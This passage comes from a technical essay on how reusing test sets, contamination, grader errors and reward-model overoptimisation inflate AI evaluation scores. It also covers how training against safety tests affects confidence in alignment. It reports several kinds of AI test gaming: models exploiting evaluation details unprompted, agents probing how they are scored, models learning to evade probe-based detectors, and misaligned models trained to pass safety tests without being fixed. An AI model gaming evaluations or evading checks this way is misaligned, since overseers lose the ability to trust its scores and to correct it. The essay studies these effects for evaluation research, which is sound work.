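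Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. In this version, a submission must win by one standard error of the difference, which is 0.9 percentage points for checkpoints that disagree on 8.4% of 1,000 items. This version resisted the majority-vote attack in simulation. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, the top of the ranking barely changed. They call the significance test heuristic because their main theorem does not cover it.

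The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. A developer who runs ten search agents in parallel, each with its own Ladder on the same items, is like an entrant with ten accounts if the agents share what they learn. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw that lets entrants severely overfit the leaderboard when the sample is small.

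In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) cut the feedback further, to one bit indicating whether the new model improved on the best so far. With 5,000 items, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the first model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh improvement's is within 4.7. The margins for the first model and all the improvements hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. With 1,000 items, the margins for the first model and the seventh improvement would be 5.3 and 10.5 points. This is the first of these guarantees that a developer with a few thousand items could use without modification.

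### Older benchmarks survived heavy reuse

The worst case was rare in the machine learning of the 2010s. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions, one of which drew more than 35,000 submissions. Entrants see their score on a public part of the test set throughout a competition, while a private part decides the final ranking. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within two percentage points and as likely to be negative as positive.

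Averages over all submissions could hide overfitting at the top, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the best 10%. In the four largest accuracy competitions, the public and private scores of these submissions differed by about one point at most. The outlying competitions mostly had tiny test sets or a faulty split. One had a public set of 90 items, and another had data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

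Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer one reason in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Chance tends to raise or lower the scores of similar models together, so trying another one adds less risk of overfitting to the test set. When they accounted for this similarity, they could test about four times as many models on the same 50,000 images with the same guarantee. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers are in effect running the Ladder by hand when they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best.

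### Language models, small sets and automated search

Two studies from 2026 tested newer systems, and both found that reusing a held-out set did less harm than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight tasks, including language modelling and image classification. The agents could reach the validation data only through a scoring program, and some made several hundred attempts. Validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight tasks. Agents that received only one-bit feedback from the Ladder produced models at least as good as those produced with full scores.

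The same agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. To detect overfitting, the researchers gave a fresh agent a description of the method in at most 128 tokens and had it try to reproduce the result without the validation data. It failed in all 38 of those cases and in 6 of the other 64. A developer could use the same test on a suspicious gain, but it would require another training run.

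In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models, including some small pretrained language models, and chose training settings directly on the test set. This inflated the scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it barely changed the ranking of models. They conclude that researchers should report such tuning openly instead of treating it as taboo. That is reasonable for rankings when everyone tunes equally, but less reassuring for a developer who needs the score itself, because tuning biases the score upward, while variation between runs can raise or lower it. Each search drew 30 random settings in advance, so the study tests selection from a fixed list more than adaptive reuse.

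Prompt and agent optimisers often work with far fewer items. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that reused 24 validation tasks. The reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 held-out tasks, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA's strong gains on one set of command-line tasks transferred weakly or negatively to a second set, although a difference between the tasks may partly explain this.

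These results probably look worse than Kaggle's mainly because the set is smaller. With 80 random guesses, the majority-vote attack reaches roughly 73% on 64 items but only 51% on 50,000. Similarity between candidates protects prompt searches about as much as it protected ImageNet researchers, but it cannot make up for a set that is a thousand times smaller. In Hu and Tang's loops, a rewritten instruction changed the result on very roughly 3% to 20% of items, compared with an average of 15% between ImageNet models.

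Automated search also removes some of the restraint that protected older benchmarks. A program can make hundreds of attempts overnight, and an optimiser that reads the failed items learns much more from each evaluation than it would from a score alone. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) treats a language model's search loop as the adaptive analyst in the theory, and finds that frontier models, without being prompted to cheat, write programs that exploit exposed details of the evaluation.

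### Tests that allow the developer to stop at any time

Another approach keeps the same items but makes it harder for a candidate to replace the current policy. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) runs both policies on the same items and ignores items where their results match. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each disagreement. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The candidate replaces the current policy as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

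If the candidate is no better, each bet is at best fair. Ville's inequality, a standard result on fair games, then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to one in 20. This limit holds however often the developer checks and whenever they stop, so the test is called "anytime-valid". An ordinary significance test's error rate rises above 5% if the developer checks after every few items and stops at the first good result.

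In exchange, PACE is less likely to detect real gains. A candidate needs at least eight wins to be accepted. In the held-out comparison where the new checkpoint won 52 disagreements and lost 32, the wealth would end at about 0.33. For a true gain of that size, PACE would accept the new checkpoint somewhat over 40% of the time on 1,000 items, compared with 71% for an ordinary one-sided test run once at the end. Staking half suits a candidate that wins three-quarters of the disagreements, but staking about a quarter would suit this one better.

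Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 reused items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. A rule that kept any change that scored higher made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% brought no improvement on a separate audit set. PACE accepted only the one real improvement, but so did a paired test of fixed size. In another experiment, with random outputs and no large gain available, the same rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged fewer than one.

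The conditions in both experiments favoured a strict test, since there was either one very large gain to find or almost nothing. In Hu and Tang's loops, stricter rules did not beat the keep-if-better rule over whole runs, even though most rewrites after the first were harmful.

PACE's guarantee covers one candidate, fixed in advance, on items not used to produce it or the current policy. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the developer picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses the items. Suppose a developer picks the best of 20 equally good checkpoints on 500 items, then uses the same items for an ordinary 5% test against an equally good current policy. With the usual correlation of 0.8, the chosen checkpoint would pass about a third of the time. The bets in PACE would not be fair in that situation either, because the developer chose the checkpoint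 for its high score on the same items.

Reuse can also make the test too strict if the current policy was selected because it got lucky on those items. Shawn acknowledges that the guarantee applies to each decision, not the whole run, and treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question. Even with fresh items for every test, 20 tests of worthless candidates could produce at least one false acceptance up to 64% of the time. Requiring a wealth of 400 instead of 20 would bring that down to 5%.

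### Rules for a set that has to last

A developer who expects to use the held-out set more than once should log every look at it, including crashed runs, informal trials and checks by colleagues. The log should record what information each person or program received. Once anyone has read the failed items, those items belong in the selection set.

The scoring program should return only pass or fail against a level fixed beforehand. Under the Hoeffding bound, testing once on 1,000 items gives a margin of error of 4.3 points. Testing five times on the same items widens the margin to 6.0 points if the program returns only pass or fail, and to 12.5 points if it returns exact scores. Dividing the items into five sets of 200 and using each set once gives a margin of 11.5 points. Dividing the items is therefore better only if the developer needs exact scores.

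The developer should replace old items with new ones on a schedule, or when the number of logged evaluations reaches a preset limit. The retired items remain useful for finding failures and choosing between candidates. If new items come from real use, the developer can draw each batch after the candidate exists, so that nobody could have fitted the candidate to it.

The developer should keep one set unused until the policy is frozen, then score the policy on it once. If the result is bad and work resumes, that set has become selection data too, and the next final check needs new items.

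## Finding out why the fresh score is lower

Selection is only one reason a chosen policy may score lower on new items than on the selection set. Items from the selection set may have leaked into its training data, the new items may come from a different source, or the search may have exploited a mistake in the grader. The policy may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A developer who blames the whole drop on selection may pay for more test items when the problem is a faulty grader.

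To tell these causes apart, the developer needs an unselected baseline, meaning a policy that nobody chose for its score on the original items. The table shows the average pattern of scores that each cause produces when acting alone.

| Cause | New items, same source | New items, new source | Same answers, independent grader | Larger selection set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance selection | Chosen policy drops, baseline does not | No further drop | No further drop | Drop shrinks |
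| Test items in the training data | Every policy trained on them drops | No further drop | No further drop | No change if the added items leaked too |
| Distribution shift | No drop | Most policies drop | No further drop | No change |
| Exploited grader error | No drop | No drop if the error carries over | Chosen policy drops more than baseline | No change |
| Test recognition | No drop | No drop while the items look like a test | No drop | No change |

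Adaptive reuse leaves the same marks as chance selection, although the drop can be much larger than the formula for a fixed list predicts.

### Luck shrinks with more items, but grader error does not

Suppose the grader gives candidate $j$ an average of $g_j$ more than it deserves. Its score on the selection set is then

$$\hat v_j = v_j + g_j + e_j,$$

where $e_j$ is its luck with the items. The winner's luck averages more than zero and an unselected policy's does not, so on average only the winner scores lower on new items. Hu and Tang call this regression to the mean. The grader error $g_j$ stays the same on new items, because it depends on the candidate and the grader and not on which items the developer happened to draw.

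If $g_j$ is the same for every candidate, all the scores are wrong by the same amount. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that such a grader still ranks everything correctly, so a search has nothing to exploit. If $g_j$ varies, selection favours the candidates that the grader overrates. Let the true values, grader errors and luck be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations $u$, $u_g$ and $s$. The winner's score is then too high, on average, by

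$$m_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{u^2+u_g^2+s^2}} \quad\text{from luck and}\quad m_K\,\frac{u_g^2}{\sqrt{u^2+u_g^2+s^2}} \quad\text{from grader error.}$$

The table applies this to the 20 checkpoints, with $u$ at 1.2 points as before and $u_g$ at 1 point.

| Selection items | Excess from luck (points) | Excess from grader error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 1.19 |

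The larger sets slightly increase the grader error because luck affects the scores less, so the grader's preferences have more influence on which checkpoint is chosen.

Wahi describes a case in which a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate given by a language-model judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Marking more items with the same judge would probably have shown the same false improvement.

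### Diagnosing a nine-point drop

A developer can separate most of these causes with three comparisons:

1. Score the chosen policy and the baseline on new items from the same source, written after the training data was collected.
2. Score both on new items from a new source, preferably one close to the policy's future use.
3. Have an independent grader, such as human experts or a separately written test suite, mark the answers from the second comparison again.

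Suppose the winning checkpoint scored 73% on the 500 selection items, but its score is 64% after all three comparisons. The baseline is the old checkpoint, and each new set has 1,000 items.

| Test | Winning checkpoint (%) | Old checkpoint (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection set | 73 | 69 | 4 |
| New items, same source | 70 | 68 | 2 |
| New items, new source | 66 | 64 | 2 |
| New source, independent grader | 64 | 64 | 0 |

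The winner loses three points on new items from the same source, while the old checkpoint loses one. Selection would explain the two extra points, and the theory predicted that it would account for an average of 1.0 to 1.7 points for these checkpoints. The one-point loss they have in common could mean that the selection set was a little easy, or that some of its items had leaked into the training data they share. Testing a model trained before those items existed would help to tell which, because it would also lose the point if the set was easy but not if the items had leaked.

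Both checkpoints score four points lower on the new source, which suggests distribution shift. The independent grader lowers the winner's score by two more points but leaves the old checkpoint's unchanged, so the original grader was overrating something that only the winner does. Selection therefore explains about two of the nine points, shared luck or leakage one, distribution shift four and grader error two. The winner's four-point lead has disappeared, but selection accounted for only half of it.

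These estimates are not equally precise. The two-point estimate for selection has a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 points, and even unlimited new items would only reduce it to 2.5, because the selection set has only 500 items. The four-point estimate for the new source has a margin of about 4.1. The grader comparison is more precise because both graders mark the same answers. If the independent grader overturned 30 of the winner's passes and 10 of its failures, and 10 of the old checkpoint's passes and 10 of its failures, the two-point difference would have a margin of about 1.5.

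The causes can also interact. A grader may make more mistakes on the new source than on the old one, so it is worth having the independent grader mark some answers from the first comparison too.

None of the three comparisons can detect test recognition, because the policy is taking a test in all of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored. To check whether the policy behaves differently when it doesn't recognise a test, the developer can present the same tasks as ordinary work, without benchmark names or other signs of a test, or grade a sample of real work after a limited release.

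### What two earlier replications found

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced the ImageNet test set and scored a decade of image-recognition models on 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. They split the drop into three gaps. In terms of accuracy $a$, with $S$ for the old test set, $D$ for the distribution behind it, and $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones, the split is

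$$a_S - a_{S'} = \underbrace{(a_S - a_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(a_D - a_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(a_{D'} - a_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}.$$

The sampling gap was at most about a point, given the size of the new set. Choosing from a fixed list could not explain the rest. With 50,000 images in the old set, even the best of 1,000 independent, equally good models would score only about 0.6 points too high. Adaptive reuse could in principle inflate scores more, so Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop varied between models. If years of tuning on the old images had caused overfitting, the later, better models should have lost the most. The model with the highest original accuracy lost 10.7 points, while AlexNet, a much older model, lost 12.5. The ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones.

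Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest images they had collected.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the difference to noise in how Recht and colleagues had chosen the images. About ten annotators had judged whether each candidate image fitted its label, and the new set was meant to match the old one in the share of annotators who agreed. Most candidates were less clear than ImageNet's images, so when a candidate had a high share, it was often partly by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new annotators about each image, the average share was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give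 or take 1.5. Chance in the selection of test images, rather than of models, therefore probably accounts for most of the drop.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examined leakage of GSM8K problems by comparing models' scores on them with scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. The new problems were not noticeably harder for people, who solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets, but this is a weak check because such early models solve very few problems of this kind.

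Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the drop to contamination, because the models most likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops. But one of the most overfitted models was not especially likely to generate the text, and the Llemma models showed almost no overfitting even though they had trained on a few GSM8K problems. The researchers suggested that developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

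Picking the best-scoring checkpoint could not have produced an 8-point drop by itself. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If 200 independent checkpoints all had a true pass rate of 70%, the best of them would score only about 3.5 points too high. The 8-point figure is the largest of many noisy differences, so it is probably somewhat overstated.

### Contamination of SWE-bench Verified

The evidence of leakage is now much more direct. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated probe of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the task description.

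OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). Many of these tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores in general but helps a model trained on the answer. For example, one task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter while reasoning about the task.

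*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) estimates how much familiarity adds to the score by testing models on disguised repositories. The tasks were reworded, files and functions renamed, definitions reordered and some code rewritten, without changing what the programs did. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming had the largest effect. The 14.4-point drop came from a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so it probably overstates the effect on the whole benchmark.

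The disguise might simply make the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and its pass rate was 17.27% with or without the disguise. This is the right comparison, but the sample is small. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its successes on the familiar tasks, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, because the disguise increased that number by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks.

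*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination by excluding the tasks it classifies as contaminated. This lowers the resolution rates of the top ten submissions by up to 11.8% in relative terms, or about nine points for a submission that scores 79%. Xu and colleagues calculated a correction of 0.9 points for chance selection for the leaders of the same benchmark. Contamination therefore appears to affect these public scores far more than selection does.

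A test on new items from the same source would not reveal another kind of leak, in which the item itself contains the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual screening in which about a third of successful patches involved a solution already present in the issue's text or comments. New issues from the same repositories may contain their solutions too.

Contamination also occurs outside coding agents. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text and not yet tuned to follow instructions. After answering one test question, some wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. When every reproduced item was marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped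 from first of the four models to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This adjustment is harsh, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway, but it also misses leaked items that the model did not write out word for word.

The same study compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with its predecessor on a set of command-line tasks. On 9 of 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. The instructions for a music task gave no vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges that the hidden test checked, though only when the researchers prompted it to list its instructions.

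### When a fitted model predicts the policy's value

The comparisons above require running the policy and observing the results. Where this is impossible, as in the refugee placements described earlier, analysts often rely on a fitted model's predictions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani and colleagues identified 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that optimised a decision with a fitted model and reported the improvement. All but two relied on model predictions to evaluate the new policy, and 35 used the same model that had chosen it.

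Some of these papers defended the practice by pointing to accurate and stable predictions, a flexible type of model, or separate data for choosing and evaluating. Bastani and colleagues prove that these safeguards can all be in place, along with random assignment in the past data, and the reported gain can still be false. Let $R(x,t)$ be the amount by which the evaluation model overestimates the result of choosing option $t$ in case $x$. If the policy chooses $\pi(x)$, the reported value is too high by an average of

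$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\pi(x))\big].$$

Using separate data ensures that the policy has not been fitted to the random errors in $R$. But if two models fitted to different data make the same systematic errors, the first will lead the policy to favour options that the second also overrates.

In a numerical version of one of their examples, a company chooses a setting between 0 and 1. The true payoff rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as the setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then falls to zero at 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data spread evenly over the range. The line's typical error is only about 6, but it predicts 99.5 at a setting of 1, so the company chooses that setting and earns nothing. A second line fitted to separate data would be identical, so the held-out evaluation would also give 99.5.

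A model that can represent the truth may still fail if it is regularised, meaning that the fitting method pulls uncertain estimates towards zero to avoid overfitting. Suppose nearly all past refugees went to city B, and a trait such as language skill affected their chance of a job equally in every city. It is hard to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B, so the regularised model attributes half of the effect to the trait in all cities and half to the trait in B alone. It then recommends city A for people with less of the trait and predicts a gain, though the city makes no difference.

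In the refugee simulation, with 33,000 past placements in 43 cities, all three kinds of predictive model showed false gains. Retraining them on resampled data did not reliably remove the problem. Bastani and colleagues stress that this does not mean the published placement methods are useless. One of the teams they criticised has since produced estimates that do not depend on predicted outcomes.

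Such estimates reweight past results, as with the logged customer requests, and are unbiased if the analyst knows the probability of each past assignment. But with 43 equally likely cities, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone to their recommended city, so the estimate relies on few results and is noisy. Adding a predictive model to the weighted estimate can reduce the noise without bringing back the bias.

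### Over-optimising a reward model

An AI developer faces a similar problem when a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, replaces human judges. New prompts do not help if the same reward model marks the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a language model against a proxy. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n it followed

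$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $d = \alpha/\beta$ the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000.

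Gao and colleagues relate the result to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it is a target. In the regressional form, which is driven by chance, the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise. With normal distributions, the expected true reward is the proxy score pulled towards the average, by the same formula that shrinks checkpoint scores. A higher proxy score then means a higher expected true reward, so optimisation may gain less than the proxy score suggests but does not make the answers worse on average. Because the gold score fell, this form alone cannot explain the result. They mainly blame the extremal form, in which optimisation reaches unusual answers that the proxy scores inaccurately, such as very long ones. In the adversarial form, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which they thought their models were too weak to do.

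When a team selects among 20 checkpoints using a finite test set and an accurate grader, the error in the selected checkpoint's score comes from chance, and testing on new items removes it. Errors in a reward model can also come from chance, but new prompts do not remove them because the reward model has already learned them. The relevant sample is the set of human comparisons used to train the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fits a newer scaling law that includes the amount of this preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

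A developer can test for exploitation by increasing $n$ in steps and having an independent grader mark the selected answers at each step. A score that levels off is consistent with noise, while a clear fall means the search has found answers the original grader overrates. The original grader's average accuracy is a poor guide to exploitation, because the search keeps only the answers that grader rates highest. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore studies how well a grader's ranking matches true quality within a fixed pool of answers, especially at the top of the ranking.

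## Choosing models with a safety test

A developer who finds through a safety test that a model deceives users or helps with dangerous requests can discard it and train another, or use the test as a training signal until the model passes. Either way, the final model passes, but this is much better evidence of safety if the developer didn't train the model to pass it.

### Discarding a failing model or training it to pass

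Matt MacDermott illustrated the difference in March 2025 with an invented example. A developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intend. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to evade, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass without making it aligned.

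Suppose the developer tries ideas at random and discards every model that fails. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, attempts on average.

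If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, nearly every model will pass, but MacDermott expects only about 10% to be aligned. Training can make a small change that gets a model past the test without removing its misalignment. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but he concedes that the 10% is a guess, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would alter training.

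Training against the test may also correct some models. Misaligned models that would fail the test make up 81% of the total. If training corrected about half of them and taught the rest to evade the test, half of all models would be aligned. That would match the result of discarding failures, with one training run instead of an average of 5.6. But the developer could not use the same test to find out how many models training had corrected.

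*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* reviews experiments that trained models against probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In one experiment on coding problems, a penalty based on a probe with about 80% accuracy stopped models from cheating in every run, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. In another, researchers rewarded models for harmful answers that the probe failed to detect, and the models learned to produce them. The review suggests that the results differ because models in the second experiment had no honest way to earn a high reward. If so, training against a test is riskiest when good behaviour is hard to find.

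### Rare alignment, shared failures and directed search

MacDermott acknowledges that aligned models may be rarer than 10% and tests weaker than 90%. The table shows how much the answer depends on these figures. With two tests, the developer keeps retraining until one model passes both.

| Share of models aligned | Test | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
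| 10% | One test, right 90% of the time | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two such tests with independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% | Two such tests, but the second repeats the first one's result half the time | 63% | 7.4 |
| 1% | One test, right 90% of the time | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | One test that 60% of aligned and 30% of misaligned models pass | 2% | 3.3 |

He accepts the 2% figure and agrees that the outlook is bleak if aligned models are extremely rare or good tests are very hard to build. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only halt AI development or train against the detector.

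MacDermott adds that a few decent, independent tests could be as good as one excellent test. Passing each independent test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the ratio of the two pass rates. The weak test in the last row doubles the odds, so passing seven such tests would raise the chance of alignment from 1% to 56%. But only about one model in 2,000 would pass all seven, which rules the method out for models that are expensive to train.

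Another objection is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Many will work if alignment turns out to be easy, and almost none will if it turns out to be hard. MacDermott agrees that testing helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubts that every idea would work even if alignment were easy.

This objection is stronger than his reply suggests, because a developer who retrains until a model passes will eventually get one that does, even if no idea works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the ideas work and an 80% chance that none does. On average, 10% of ideas still work, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after five others have failed has only a 6% chance, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the ideas works. A developer who never gives up ends with an aligned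 model only 18% of the time. With a limit of two attempts, the developer gets a passing model about 30% of the time, and that model has a 45% chance of being aligned.

Attempts may also fail together because they share most of their training. If the developer goes back only to a late checkpoint and changes the last stage, a flaw from an earlier stage will probably remain in every model.

The calculation also assumes random draws, whereas developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually push a score as high as they can. MacDermott acknowledges this but argues that much of development is still trying things until one works, and that overfitting to validation data is a far smaller problem in practice than overfitting to training data. The Kaggle competitions support him, but GEPA's inflated scores on 16 validation items do not. The risk of overfitting depends heavily on what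 the developer learns from a failure. Knowing only that a model failed gives little guidance for the next attempt, but a developer who reads the failed conversations and writes training examples to fix them is close to training against the test.

One critic argued that there is nothing special about leaving the test out of training, because the ordinary training objective already has some correlation with it. Strengthening that correlation might produce more aligned models but make a pass less informative, so the best balance would depend on how many times the developer can retrain. This describes the trade-off fairly, but the developer can't find the best balance without knowing how often training corrects a model and how often it teaches the model to evade the test.

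### Models that pass by luck

An unacceptable model can also pass a test with a limited number of items by chance. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable models that each have a 5% chance of passing, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, as with 20 PACE tests on fresh items. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would need a test that each unacceptable model has only a 0.26% chance of passing.

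The risk is lower if some of the models are acceptable, because one of those may pass first. If 10% of models are acceptable and 95% of those pass, the first model to pass is acceptable 68% of the time. If only 1% are acceptable, this falls to 16%.

Testing the passing model again on new items catches most lucky passes. An unacceptable model with a 5% chance of passing one set has a 0.25% chance of passing two independent sets. Retesting does not help if the model reliably evades this kind of test, just as new items do not remove a grader's systematic errors.

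If a developer keeps models because they passed a safety test, their scores tend to overstate how safe they are, even when the models are acceptable. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) uses the title phrase for the systematic overvaluation of any uncertain prospect that someone chooses because its estimate exceeds a threshold. To satisfice is to settle for an option that is good enough. Marks considers this curse more general than the winner's curse and the optimiser's curse. It does not require competing candidates, so it also affects a developer who tests a single model and releases it only if it passes.

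Suppose a developer's models refuse an average of 93% of dangerous requests, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between models. The developer requires a score of at least 95% on a test of 500 requests. About 14% of models pass, with an average score of 96.0%. The passing models' true refusal rates average 94.9%, just below the requirement.

If the developer noticed after several releases that released models do 1.1 points worse than their scores, deducting 1.1 points from every new score would not be enough. The deduction has the same effect as raising the pass mark, and models that clear a higher mark have been luckier on average, so their scores before the deduction would be 1.4 points too high. Antler and Bachi's *Naive Calibration* models a related problem, in which a decision-maker doesn't know how estimates relate to the truth and has to rely on data generated by the decision process.

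### Choosing the most capable model that passes

Developers usually want the most capable model that is safe enough, so they choose the model with the highest capability score among those that pass a safety test. If more capable models also tend to be less safe, this rule favours models close to the safety limit, including some that are over it and passed by luck. If capability is unrelated to safety, the rule doesn't favour such models, but the satisficer's curse still inflates the safety scores of the models that pass.

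Suppose a developer releases the most capable checkpoint that passes a safety test, and the limit is compliance with 5% of dangerous requests. Of 20 checkpoints, the ten most capable have a true compliance rate of 6%, and the other ten have a rate of 4%. On a test of 500 requests, each unsafe checkpoint has a 20% chance of passing by complying with no more than 25. If their results are independent, at least one of them passes 89% of the time, and the developer then releases an unsafe checkpoint. If all the checkpoints face the same requests and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, this happens a little over 40% of the time.

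A stricter limit on the sample reduces the risk. Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, study problems where the aim is to minimise a cost while keeping the probability of failure below a limit $\ell$. They replace the true probability with the share of failures in a sample of $n$ cases, as in SAA, and require that share to be at most $a$. If $a$ is below $\ell$ and $U$ candidates on the list are truly unacceptable, then

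$$P(\text{any unacceptable candidate passes}) \le U e^{-2n(\ell-a)^2}.$$

The proof follows the same steps as the earlier range-based bound. For an error probability of $\alpha$, a sufficient number of items is

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2(\ell-a)^2}\ln\frac{U}{\alpha}.$$

The developer does not know $U$ but can safely use the number of candidates on the list instead. For 20 checkpoints, a true limit of 5%, a sample limit of 3% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 7,490 items. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when failures are rare, and the Chernoff bound, which uses the failure rate itself, requires only about 1,230. As with the earlier sample-size formulas, if a search reacts to safety scores, the developer has to count every candidate it could have produced.

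A zero-failure test like the earlier ones needs only 117 items to give the same guarantee. But a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 2%, well within the limit, would pass that test only 9% of the time, compared with about 99% for the 1,230-item test.

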